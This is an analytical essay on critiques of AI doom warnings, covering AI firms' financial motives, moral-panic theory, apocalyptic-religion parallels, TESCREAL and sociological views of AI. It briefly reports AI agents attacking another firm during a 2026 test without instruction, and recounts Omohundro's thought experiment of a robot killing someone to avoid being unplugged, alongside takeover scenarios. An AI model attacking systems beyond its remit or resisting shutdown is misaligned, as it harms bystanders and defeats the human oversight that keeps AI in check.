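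Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype." For example, a campaigner who says that a company's chatbot will soon control how everyone votes has accepted the company's boasts about its product, and may be spreading them more effectively than its advertisements. Vinsel was mainly thinking of outside critics, but Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, applies the word to people inside the industry.

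Luccioni and LaCroix apply the idea to protesters. They point out that "AI" covers everything from a small program that looks for breast cancer in medical images to the largest language models, as well as machines that don't exist. Placards at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. In their view, protesting against all of this as one thing helps portray it as a single being with a will of its own, as the companies' warnings do.

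Companies that sell AI can benefit from the vagueness of the term. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an interview in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, predicted that in four or five years the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel, and said that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the programs that help most with climate research are mainly small ones that make predictions, while companies are building data centres for language models that need vastly more energy. Calling both "AI" lets companies use the benefits of the small programs to justify the energy use of the large ones.

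Luccioni and LaCroix have less evidence that protest strengthens the threat story. They don't measure whether seeing a demonstration made anyone believe that AI was more powerful or its makers more valuable. Some of their examples also count against the claim. San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction, which can hardly help the companies, whatever the protesters meant by "AI". The halts do support the paper's practical advice, though, because a data centre is a specific thing that a city can refuse.

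### Is the fear of AI a moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix call the public reaction a moral panic, a term they take from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In 1972 he described how British newspapers, politicians and magistrates treated minor fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, as a threat to the nation. In Cohen's model, the media exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn the people involved, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic. The people condemned become "folk devils", and the problems behind the original anxiety go unsolved.

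Luccioni and LaCroix say the panic over AI differs from this model in two ways. The heads and investors of the AI companies are raising the alarm, rather than outsiders. The folk devil is also an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product, rather than a group of vulnerable people.

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic, and the fear of AI clearly meets only one of them.

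| Criterion | The fear of AI |
|---|---|
| Concern: many people worry | Met. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 |
| Hostility: they blame an identifiable group | Partly met. Many blame the AI companies, which are far from defenceless |
| Consensus: they agree that the threat is serious | Partly met. Many Americans are concerned about extinction from AI, but few think AI its likeliest cause |
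| Disproportion: the fear exceeds the harm | Unknown for extinction, because forecasters' estimates are so far apart |
| Volatility: the fear comes and goes suddenly | Doubtful. News coverage surged in September 2026, but concern in Pew's polls had stayed about level from 2023 to 2025 |

Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds objective harm, so disproportion matters most. Yet their abstract calls the anxieties behind the panic "genuine and justified", and much of the paper describes real damage to workers, artists and the environment. Presumably they mean that people are right to be anxious but wrong about the cause. Cohen's model allows for that, but then their complaint is that the fear has the wrong target, and they would still have to show that it is too large. Their main evidence is research on AI companions, which found that early fears of social isolation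 were often exaggerated, but this has no bearing on extinction. Calling the fear of extinction a moral panic assumes from the start that the risk is small.

### Jack Clark in Bangkok

The October 2026 lecture in which Clark announced the singularity fits the four steps unusually well. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and by late September newspapers reported a planned valuation of about $2 trillion. On 17 October Clark addressed hundreds of government and finance officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. He told them to expect "great wealth and potentially great peril" and asked for international cooperation on "unusual and serious rules", according to Report. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he gave governments only a "small number of years" to act.

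Shortly before Anthropic was to ask investors for a record sum, one of its executives told the world's finance officials that its technology might transform the economy or cause a disaster, and advised them on how to regulate it. The Polish news site TVN24's report on the lecture, *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić*, mentioned the planned sale and noted that he wanted especially strict supervision of biological research. Such rules would probably leave most of Anthropic's business unchanged.

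But Clark also asked for more public oversight, when O'Sullivan would expect him to deflect it. On a panel the day before, he complained that his children's toys faced more regulation than the "literal superintelligence" he works on and said that companies must not make these decisions alone, as Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026) reports. A critic can answer that supporting oversight in general requires no sacrifice until somebody drafts a law.

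The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) describes a lecture at Oxford that May, in which Clark made similar forecasts. But the lecture came only a few weeks before the confidential filing, and Anthropic had already been raising money privately for years. Because the company is nearly always looking for investors, almost any warning it gives will come at a time when it wants funding, so the date of a lecture can't show why Clark gave it.

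The share price doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody can separate the effect of one lecture from that of all the other news. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion on the broadest count, well below the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. The next day the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly took it past $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Over those weeks investors learned, among much else, that Anthropic had gone from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

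Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks. Talk of extinction evidently didn't frighten many investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. In the filing, Anthropic presents danger mostly as a threat to its business, saying that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

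### Facts that the critique must explain

I. J. Good wrote about extermination by machines in 1959, before there was an AI industry, and neither he nor Vinge had an AI company to promote. That rules out the crudest version of the critique, that the companies made up the danger. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) comes close to that version. Messer, an entrepreneur, says that people used to warn about lost jobs and switched to superintelligence in late 2023 because the jobs hadn't disappeared. But the one-sentence statement on extinction had come out that May, and Bostrom's book nine years before.

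O'Sullivan argues more convincingly that an old idea still needs money and connections to spread. He traces this one from Cold War strategists to internet forums, and then to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through rational calculation. Its donors paid for research on AI safety, and it encouraged people to take jobs in government and the leading AI laboratories. This may well explain why politicians heard about superintelligence before they heard about other dangers. However, as Seymour acknowledges in Jacobin, fear of AI was also one reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Some founders therefore already believed in the threat, and their financial interest grew out of that belief.

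Many of the people who warn about AI also have nothing to sell, or gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, as Ball notes. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

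Critics can reply that sincerity makes no difference, because an industry that profits from frightening stories can promote people who believe them. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. Messer replies that the warnings make the people who give them important. That motive could apply even to a retired professor, but it also applies to nearly everyone else. Critics of AI have books and podcasts to sell, and Messer co-founded a company that sells AI software to businesses. If a wish to be important counts as an interest, asking who has an interest doesn't help anyone decide whom to trust.

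In 2026 some warnings came with actions that cost money. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and paused training again in September. Later that month it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its share sale while the risks were growing, the Los Angeles Times reports. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because a company that only wanted to sound dangerous could do that without losing money. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is similar evidence to the extent that the people behind it own shares, since slower progress could make those shares worth less.

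A critic would answer that the pauses followed a summer of break-ins. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has ordinary reasons to stop and repair its product, such as lawsuits and nervous customers, and it might do so even if it thought talk of extinction was nonsense. Critics can also point out that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, yet Anthropic went ahead with its share sale and, according to The Tech Portal, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. Anthropic's defenders can say that it proposed a slowdown for everyone, and that stopping alone would only give its rivals the lead. O'Sullivan complains that every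 company justifies its speed by pointing to someone less careful.

The companies' lobbying doesn't fully support either side. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, which Newsom signed. The companies clearly didn't welcome every rule about extreme risks, contrary to what a simple theory of regulatory capture would predict.

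Critics could improve the theory by predicting that companies will support rules that make them publish what they already do, and oppose rules that make them pay for damage. The voluntary White House accord fits this prediction, and the record in California mostly does. The 2024 California bill would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, while the 2025 law mainly requires them to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. But companies in most industries prefer disclosure to liability, including companies that insist their products are harmless, so the pattern is weak evidence of why AI companies talk about extinction.

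### Benefit, motive and truth

The critics are making up to three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- AI companies benefit when people believe that AI could destroy humanity.
- The people who run them say so because they benefit.
- What they say is false.

The benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings bring in more money than they drive away. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risks can also be real.

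O'Sullivan also makes a claim about motive when he calls the companies' sleight of hand "neither accidental nor benign." He infers this mainly from the effects, which aren't enough to establish motive. A company that makes smoke alarms benefits when people fear fire, but its founder may have gone into the business after their own house burned down. Better evidence would be internal messages that discuss the sales value of a warning, or a pattern of executives warning more before they raise money and less when a warning would lose them a contract. Researchers could look for that pattern in old speeches and funding announcements.

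Proving that someone had a bad motive for warning about AI would remove a reason to believe the warning, but it wouldn't show that the warning was false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is a threat to humanity, and then hears an executive say that it is. If the executive would be 90 percent likely to say this when it was true and 30 percent likely when it was false, the person should raise the estimate to 25 percent. If the executive would be just as likely to say it either way, because fear is good for business, the statement isn't evidence and the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

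The companies also benefit when people believe that AI is safe, because customers buy more of it and governments regulate it less. They therefore have a financial interest in both the claim that AI is dangerous and the claim that it is safe. Since these claims can't both be false, a financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030 but treats Coxon's thread as evidence of what people in the laboratories think. O'Sullivan is less interested in whether the forecast is true than in who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming, which he calls the fundamental question. He says his own proposals, such as public ownership of computing resources and requiring proof of safety before a system's release, don't depend on whether AGI arrives.

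That is true of the proposals, but the forecast still matters a great deal to anyone deciding how strict the proof of safety should be. If the danger is real, the conflict of interest that O'Sullivan describes becomes more serious, because the companies control much of the evidence about the danger. When METR investigated how fast Anthropic was speeding up its own research, Anthropic decided which findings the public could read.

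## Is belief in the singularity a form of apocalyptic religion?

Critics who don't accuse anyone of greed often say that belief in the singularity is a religion in disguise. Bostrom said he avoided the word "singularity" partly because of its religious aura. Scholars of religion have studied the resemblance in detail, and they mean something more specific by it than fervent belief.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that "apocalypse", which in ordinary speech means the end of the world, properly means a text that unveils a divine secret. Apocalypticism is a view of history in which the present world is corrupt, a break is coming soon, a transformed world (or no world) will follow, and a small group knows this in advance.

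The Panacea Society, which Geraci and Robinson describe, had all four. Mabel Barltrop and a few followers founded it in Bedford, England, in 1919, just after the First World War, and declared that she was the daughter of God. Members bought houses near hers because they believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden and that they would live there forever with Jesus. They also campaigned for bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies. The last member died in 2012. In 2018, scholars met on the Society's lawn to discuss AI and the apocalypse.

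### Heaven in a computer

Robert Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books about robots share the structure of early Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, evil powers make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those powers, and the faithful will live in a new kingdom in purified bodies. In the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because they have bodies, which learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Both men predict that machines will soon surpass us and that we will escape death by uploading our minds into computers. They also expect to bring back the dead as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people.

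Most of these writers don't believe in God, but evolution plays a similar part in their books, because they present its outcome as certain and good.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, looked for the influence of these ideas outside the books. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. The engineers mostly built robots without needing those ideas. In a survey of robot hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one of the books, but he advertised the survey on a robotics website and so probably reached the keenest hobbyists. He found clearer signs of influence among officials and funders. A committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil in a 2007 report on nanotechnology, and Kurzweil's Singularity University opened at a NASA research park with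 money from Google.

Geraci contrasts this with Japan. In Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, manufactured objects can have spiritual power just as natural ones can, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. People there could regard a robot as sacred without expecting it to end the world. If Geraci is right, the apocalyptic story comes more from Western religious history than from the technology, but he has only a handful of Japanese examples and says that scholars need much more data.

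He was writing about people who looked forward to the singularity, and his analysis fits less well when critics apply it to people who dread it. In an excerpt that ThePrint published from his later book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that apocalyptic believers expect a better world after the end. He calls Hollywood disaster films merely eschatological (concerned with last things) because they only show the end. By that definition, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone isn't apocalyptic, because nobody would be left to enjoy a better world. They also think people can prevent this, and they campaign for a treaty, which they would have no reason to do if they believed the end was part of a fixed plan.

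But the difference is only partial. Many people who warn about AI also think that a superintelligence with the right goals would bring something close to paradise. The Bible also contains conditional warnings, and Yudkowsky's warning is closer to these than to the Book of Revelation. Jonah, for example, told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared it.

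### Anxiety in both camps

The anthropologist Beth Singler contributed a study of hope and despair to the same symposium. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that anxiety is at the root of both.

Singler's example of hope was a two-day conference of transhumanists, people who want to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. About 60 people attended, mostly young men. One speaker told them they had a moral duty to eliminate suffering by redesigning human beings, and that writing journal articles about it was not enough. Singler thought this expressed a deep unhappiness with the world as it is. When she suggested that the group's search for the ultimate good resembled talk about God, members strongly denied it.

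As an example of despair, Singler used LessWrong, the internet forum that Yudkowsky founded, and especially a 2010 post that readers called Roko's Basilisk. The post described a future superintelligence that would punish anyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead by simulating them. Some readers were so distressed that Yudkowsky banned the subject. Singler compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Some forum members had also noticed the likeness.

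Singler observed what people did and said, which Geraci couldn't do by reading books. However, the Basilisk is poor evidence of what most people on the forum believed, because it was one member's thought experiment and Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, suppressed it. Anyone who took it seriously would also hurry to build the machine, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky now wants.

### Six stages of prophecy

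Thelot (2026) divides stories about the end of the world into six stages and finds an equivalent for each in AI. The essay, *The AI Apocalypse*, was written for the US-based Social Science Research Council.

| Stage | In religious prophecy | In Thelot's account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A prophet warns of what is coming | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
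| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final crisis | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves the world | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A perfect kingdom | Abundance, and life as a digital mind |

Thelot has to combine ideas from people who disagree to fill all six rows, and few people hold all six ideas. The flawed body and the digital afterlife come from Kurzweil's side of the argument, while the existential risk comes from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

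He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The stages don't support that conclusion. His own secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment, and a real asteroid would fit the stages as well as an imaginary one. Any large danger that people could survive with expert help will have a warning, a crisis, a rescue and a better time afterwards.

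Thelot is more persuasive when he asks who would be saved. Uploading a mind or leaving the planet would be expensive, so salvation may be only for people who can pay. His question is worth asking about Kurzweil's future even if nothing in that future resembles the Book of Revelation.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, criticises Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made that kind of history central to a 2024 paper. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they asked how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI, and traced the answer to eugenics, the 20th-century movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that a bundle of seven ideologies connects the two:

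- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: people should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman minds.
- Singularitarianism: the singularity is coming, and people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism: people should merge with machines and spread intelligence through the universe.
- Rationalism: in this case, the effort of the community around LessWrong to reason better.
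- Effective altruism: people should calculate how to do the most good.
- Longtermism: the people who could live in the distant future are so numerous that protecting their existence is a top moral priority.

The historical evidence starts with the biologist Julian Huxley. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to his work in 1957, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An organised transhumanist movement followed in the late 1980s with the extropians. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes this movement as part of a "second wave" of eugenics, which relied on new technology and left the choices to individuals. Some people were involved in more than one of these movements. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later supplied some of longtermism's main arguments.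 Yudkowsky wrote on the extropians' mailing list before he helped to found the Singularity Institute.

*Cosmos-politanism*, a scholarly history of transhumanist ideas, starts even earlier, with the First World War, so the critics did not invent these connections. It is less clear what the connections imply about people working on AI today. Gebru and Torres say that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. But forced sterilisation by a state is very different from a parent screening an embryo for disease, and calling both "eugenics" can make the second sound like the first. Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know about these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with one of them accepts the others.

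Critics object that the TESCREAL label groups opponents together. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, once called himself a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Yudkowsky, who is given the same label, wants governments to stop AI development. Torres replies that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical", and both do imagine a posthuman civilisation spread across the stars. But Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label is informative, and the label is very little help in predicting whether someone supports a moratorium, which is the main political question.

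*Against TESCREALISM* objects that Gebru and Torres argue by association. People can group any view with worse ones, as when they try to discredit an atheist by counting the victims of godless regimes. The objection is a little unfair, because Gebru and Torres's grouping isn't arbitrary. The movements in it shared mailing lists, institutions and donors. Even so, an idea's bad origins don't refute it. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a committed eugenicist, and computer scientists use his formula every day.

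Their paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since he thinks nobody knows how to check a superintelligence before it is too late.

### Does every generation expect the end?

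In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor compares the fear of AI with earlier fears of technology. In the 1860s some British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took little notice. In his account, the public began to fear that machines would destroy the world only after the First World War, when people reasoned that the next war's weapons would be worse. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly by air attack.

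Nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming followed. Landau-Taylor finds the same steps each time. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation in an extreme case. Some then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, with careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

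The date of 1918 is too precise, since H. G. Wells, one of the most popular novelists in Britain, had already described aerial bombing bringing down civilisation in *The War in the Air* in 1908. Landau-Taylor's assessments of the individual dangers are also his own opinions. He says the models behind nuclear winter have held up badly, but several climate scientists still defend them.

His list also mixes two kinds of failed prediction. Some were mistaken from the start, such as the global famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s. Others failed at least partly because people acted. Landau-Taylor attributes the cleaner air of rich countries to equipment that governments required, and he mentions that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so it would be a mistake to count the ozone warnings as a false alarm.

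He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits. His main complaint is that people who fear AI jump from the claim that superintelligence is possible to the claim that it is near, and cover the gap with impressive graphs. This was a fair description of many forecasts. But seven months later METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That measurement is uncertain, but it is evidence about how soon AI might become very capable, though not about whether it would then kill anyone.

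### Have the prophecies failed?

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci wrote that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true, and that Moravec's seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. He acknowledged that Moravec and Kurzweil at least had trends that anyone could measure. The table compares five well-known forecasts with what had happened by November 2026.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
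|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the 20th century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | A computer with the power of a human brain for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Right about computing power, by his own measure, and early both times. No machine matched human intelligence by 2010 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. He would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030 | Arguable for 2023. The year 2030 has not come |
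| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Neither date has come |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Neither date has come |

Only Good was plainly wrong. Moravec put the brain's power at ten trillion calculations a second, and in 2003 Virginia Tech built a computer that fast for about $5 million. If he made an error, it was to expect that much computing power to be a large part of what a mind requires. Vinge's thirty years ended a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He was wrong unless systems of that kind lead to superhuman intelligence, in which case people will say that the means existed on time.

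Von Foerster's half-serious date for an infinite population, 13 November 2026, has also passed. The population was still finite.

Groups whose prophecies keep failing usually move the date, but the predicted dates for the singularity have moved less than that pattern would suggest. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote over a span of 17 years, and each named a year close to 2030. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for human-level AI since 1999. They may all have extrapolated the same trend in computer chips, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

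*AI 2027* has revised its dates openly. Palladium quotes a note added to the scenario that gives the original median estimates as 2028 to 2032. In December 2025, the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. Two months later, it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as described. At that speed, the events that the scenario places in September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. In spring 2026, the project moved its forecasts earlier again. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and few prophets publish assessments of their own predictions, though a critic may still see a date that keeps shifting.

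Yudkowsky avoids this problem by refusing to give dates. That is honest if he doesn't know them, but it also means there is no deadline by which his prediction could be proved wrong.

The closest parallel with failed prophecy may come from optimists about the singularity. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. Altman's announcement that the singularity has arrived is about as hard to check, because it involves no single tipping point that anyone could observe.

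### What a resemblance can explain

A religious background may well explain why stories about superintelligence spread so easily in America, or why uploading appeals to people who would never go to church. It doesn't establish whether a machine that is better at research would design a still better machine. That depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much computing the experiments need. As with financial motives, the origin of a belief is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Geraci himself leaves open whether the predictions are true.

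The long record of failed doomsdays is also weaker evidence than it looks. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all wrong or still to come. But a list of predictions of human extinction could never include a correct one, because nobody would be alive to record it.

Suppose people on 1,000 planets each face ten predictions of extinction, one after another. If each prediction has a 10 percent chance of coming true, people on about 350 planets survive all ten. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, people on about 990 do. Historians on every surviving planet would find the same record of ten failed predictions. Their survival would still be some evidence that they live on the safer kind of planet, because more of those planets survive. A historian who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely could raise the probability of living on a safe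 one to about 74 percent, or odds of about three to one. Ten failures in ten attempts would normally be much stronger evidence against a theory. Some philosophers doubt that survivors can infer even this much.

This defence covers only predictions that everyone will die. People can observe whether a machine matches human researchers, whether AI agents resist being switched off, and whether an accident kills thousands. Anyone who has predicted such things by a certain date can't excuse a poor record by saying that no one would survive to see a correct prediction.

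## Why do sociologists object to treating AI as an outside threat to society?

In their 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek compared the arrival of superhuman AI to a message from an advanced alien civilisation saying that it would reach Earth in a few decades. They thought people wouldn't simply wait for the aliens to arrive, but were more or less doing that with AI.

Many sociologists object to comparing AI to aliens because people decide how AI is built and used. Companies build, own and pay to run the systems, managers buy them for workplaces such as hospitals, and employees follow or ignore their output. A story in which AI is an outside force acting on society leaves out these people and most of the moments when somebody could have decided differently.

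A sociologist can make this objection and still think AI is very dangerous. In Entman's terms, the objection is about the cause of the danger and therefore the remedy.

### Does technology develop by itself?

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) finds what he calls technological determinism in both hopeful and frightening stories about AI. This is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. People who look forward to merging with machines and those who dread being ruled by them tend to agree that general AI will come whatever anyone does.

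Sociologists of technology mostly reject determinism because they keep finding choices when they study how a particular technology developed. The historian David Noble described one such choice from the late 1940s, when American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, the machine recorded the movements as a skilled machinist made a part, then repeated them. In numerical control, engineers wrote the instructions in an office. The US Air Force paid for numerical control, and Noble argued that managers preferred it because it took control of the work away from machinists. Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by hand, so the managers' desire for power may not be the only reason it won.

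Determinists have evidence too. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that stopping one inventor may achieve very little. Vinge thought banning superhuman AI would also achieve little, because governments and companies compete with each other. But competition is a social cause, and competitors have sometimes agreed to limits.

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position in between, arguing that people can shape a technology fairly easily while it is young, but that it gains momentum as they build power stations for it, train staff and invest their savings. If he is right, anyone who rejects determinism has a reason to act on AI soon, before too much money is invested in it.

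Governments often write as if AI's effects on society were already settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet the four countries plan quite different futures with it, which would be surprising if the technology determined what happens. Verdegem, in *AI for Everyone?*, describes the same assumption among businesses.

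### The people in an AI system

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, propose a broader meaning for "AI system". They call a program, along with any sensors and moving parts, a computational artefact. An AI system is the artefact together with the people who use it and the arrangements under which they use it. If the artefact is a military drone that selects its own targets, the AI system also includes the officers who decide when to launch it, the staff who monitor it, and the governments that treat its strikes as acts of war.

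Johnson and Verdicchio call leaving these people out "sociotechnical blindness". They think it makes machines seem more independent than they are, and that the word "autonomy" adds to the confusion. Engineers call a program autonomous if it selects its actions while it runs, without asking anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a program that buys shares in the best company it can find. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its owner to choose and another picks at random. The second version is more autonomous in the engineers' sense, but picking at random doesn't give it free will. Someone who has never written software may hear "autonomous" and imagine a machine with interests of its own. In a companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio call many of the public warnings about AI "alarmist and unrealistic".

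Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person trying to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is off. They ask who gave the robot an arm that could hold a knife and the software to use it, and they hold that person responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio's answer assumes that a machine can act only within limits its designers set, even if it learns. As evidence, they mention a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist insults from Twitter users but didn't learn to do anything new, such as use internet banking. This was reasonable in 2017. Today's AI agents can write and run new programs, browse the web and send messages, so their designers can't list in advance everything the agents might do. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Johnson and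 Verdicchio are still right that people are responsible, since people built the agents, gave them those tools and ran the test. But their argument no longer shows that machines will stay within the limits their designers set.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, goes further and denies that AI systems have any agency, because they lack intentions of their own. He argues that saying an AI "decided" something diverts attention from the company or public authority that bought the system for its own purposes. This argument is a good reason to ask a bank, rather than its software, why it refused a loan. It is less useful when an AI agent does something its owner didn't want, because asking the owner won't stop the agent.

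### One name for many machines

To argue about whether AI will save or destroy society, people have to assume that AI is one definite thing. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how this assumption escaped the controversy. Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied people's use of machines since the 1980s, treats "AI" as a label for techniques that extract statistical patterns from large datasets. In a passage that the education researcher Stephen Downes quotes, she blames a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists, politicians and the public aren't sure what the word refers to but assume somebody else knows.

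In her view, fierce arguments about AI can strengthen this impression, because both sides refer to AI as "it". Luccioni and LaCroix make much the same point when they complain about protesters.

One way to apply Suchman's advice is to replace the word "AI" with a description of what the particular system does. "AI will take over hospitals" could mean that a program will schedule the nurses, that another will look for tumours in scans, or that an agent will have access to every patient's records. A bad schedule, a missed tumour and a leaked record call for different precautions, and the original sentence doesn't help anyone choose between them.

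The objection has weakened somewhat since 2023, because a single language model can now write software, answer patients' questions and operate a web browser. People who fear extinction can also make their case without the word "AI". Bostrom's argument, for instance, is about any machine that greatly exceeds human intelligence, however it works.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Henry Farrell and three colleagues, compares large models to markets and state bureaucracies, which also process information so that very large numbers of people can coordinate. On this view, a language model is more like a new kind of institution than a new creature, and it reorganises what people have already written. That makes AI more familiar but not necessarily safer, since markets and bureaucracies have been involved in some of history's worst disasters.

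### Can a machine join a society?

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts stories about superhuman machines for a different reason. *Artifictional Intelligence* (Collins, 2018) argued that the greater danger is people surrendering to stupid computers. *Computer says* (Timms, 2018) repeats his example of an airline ticket system that failed to recognise "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. Anyone at the check-in desk could have seen that they were. The error became a problem for the passenger only because the airline had let the computer make the final decision.

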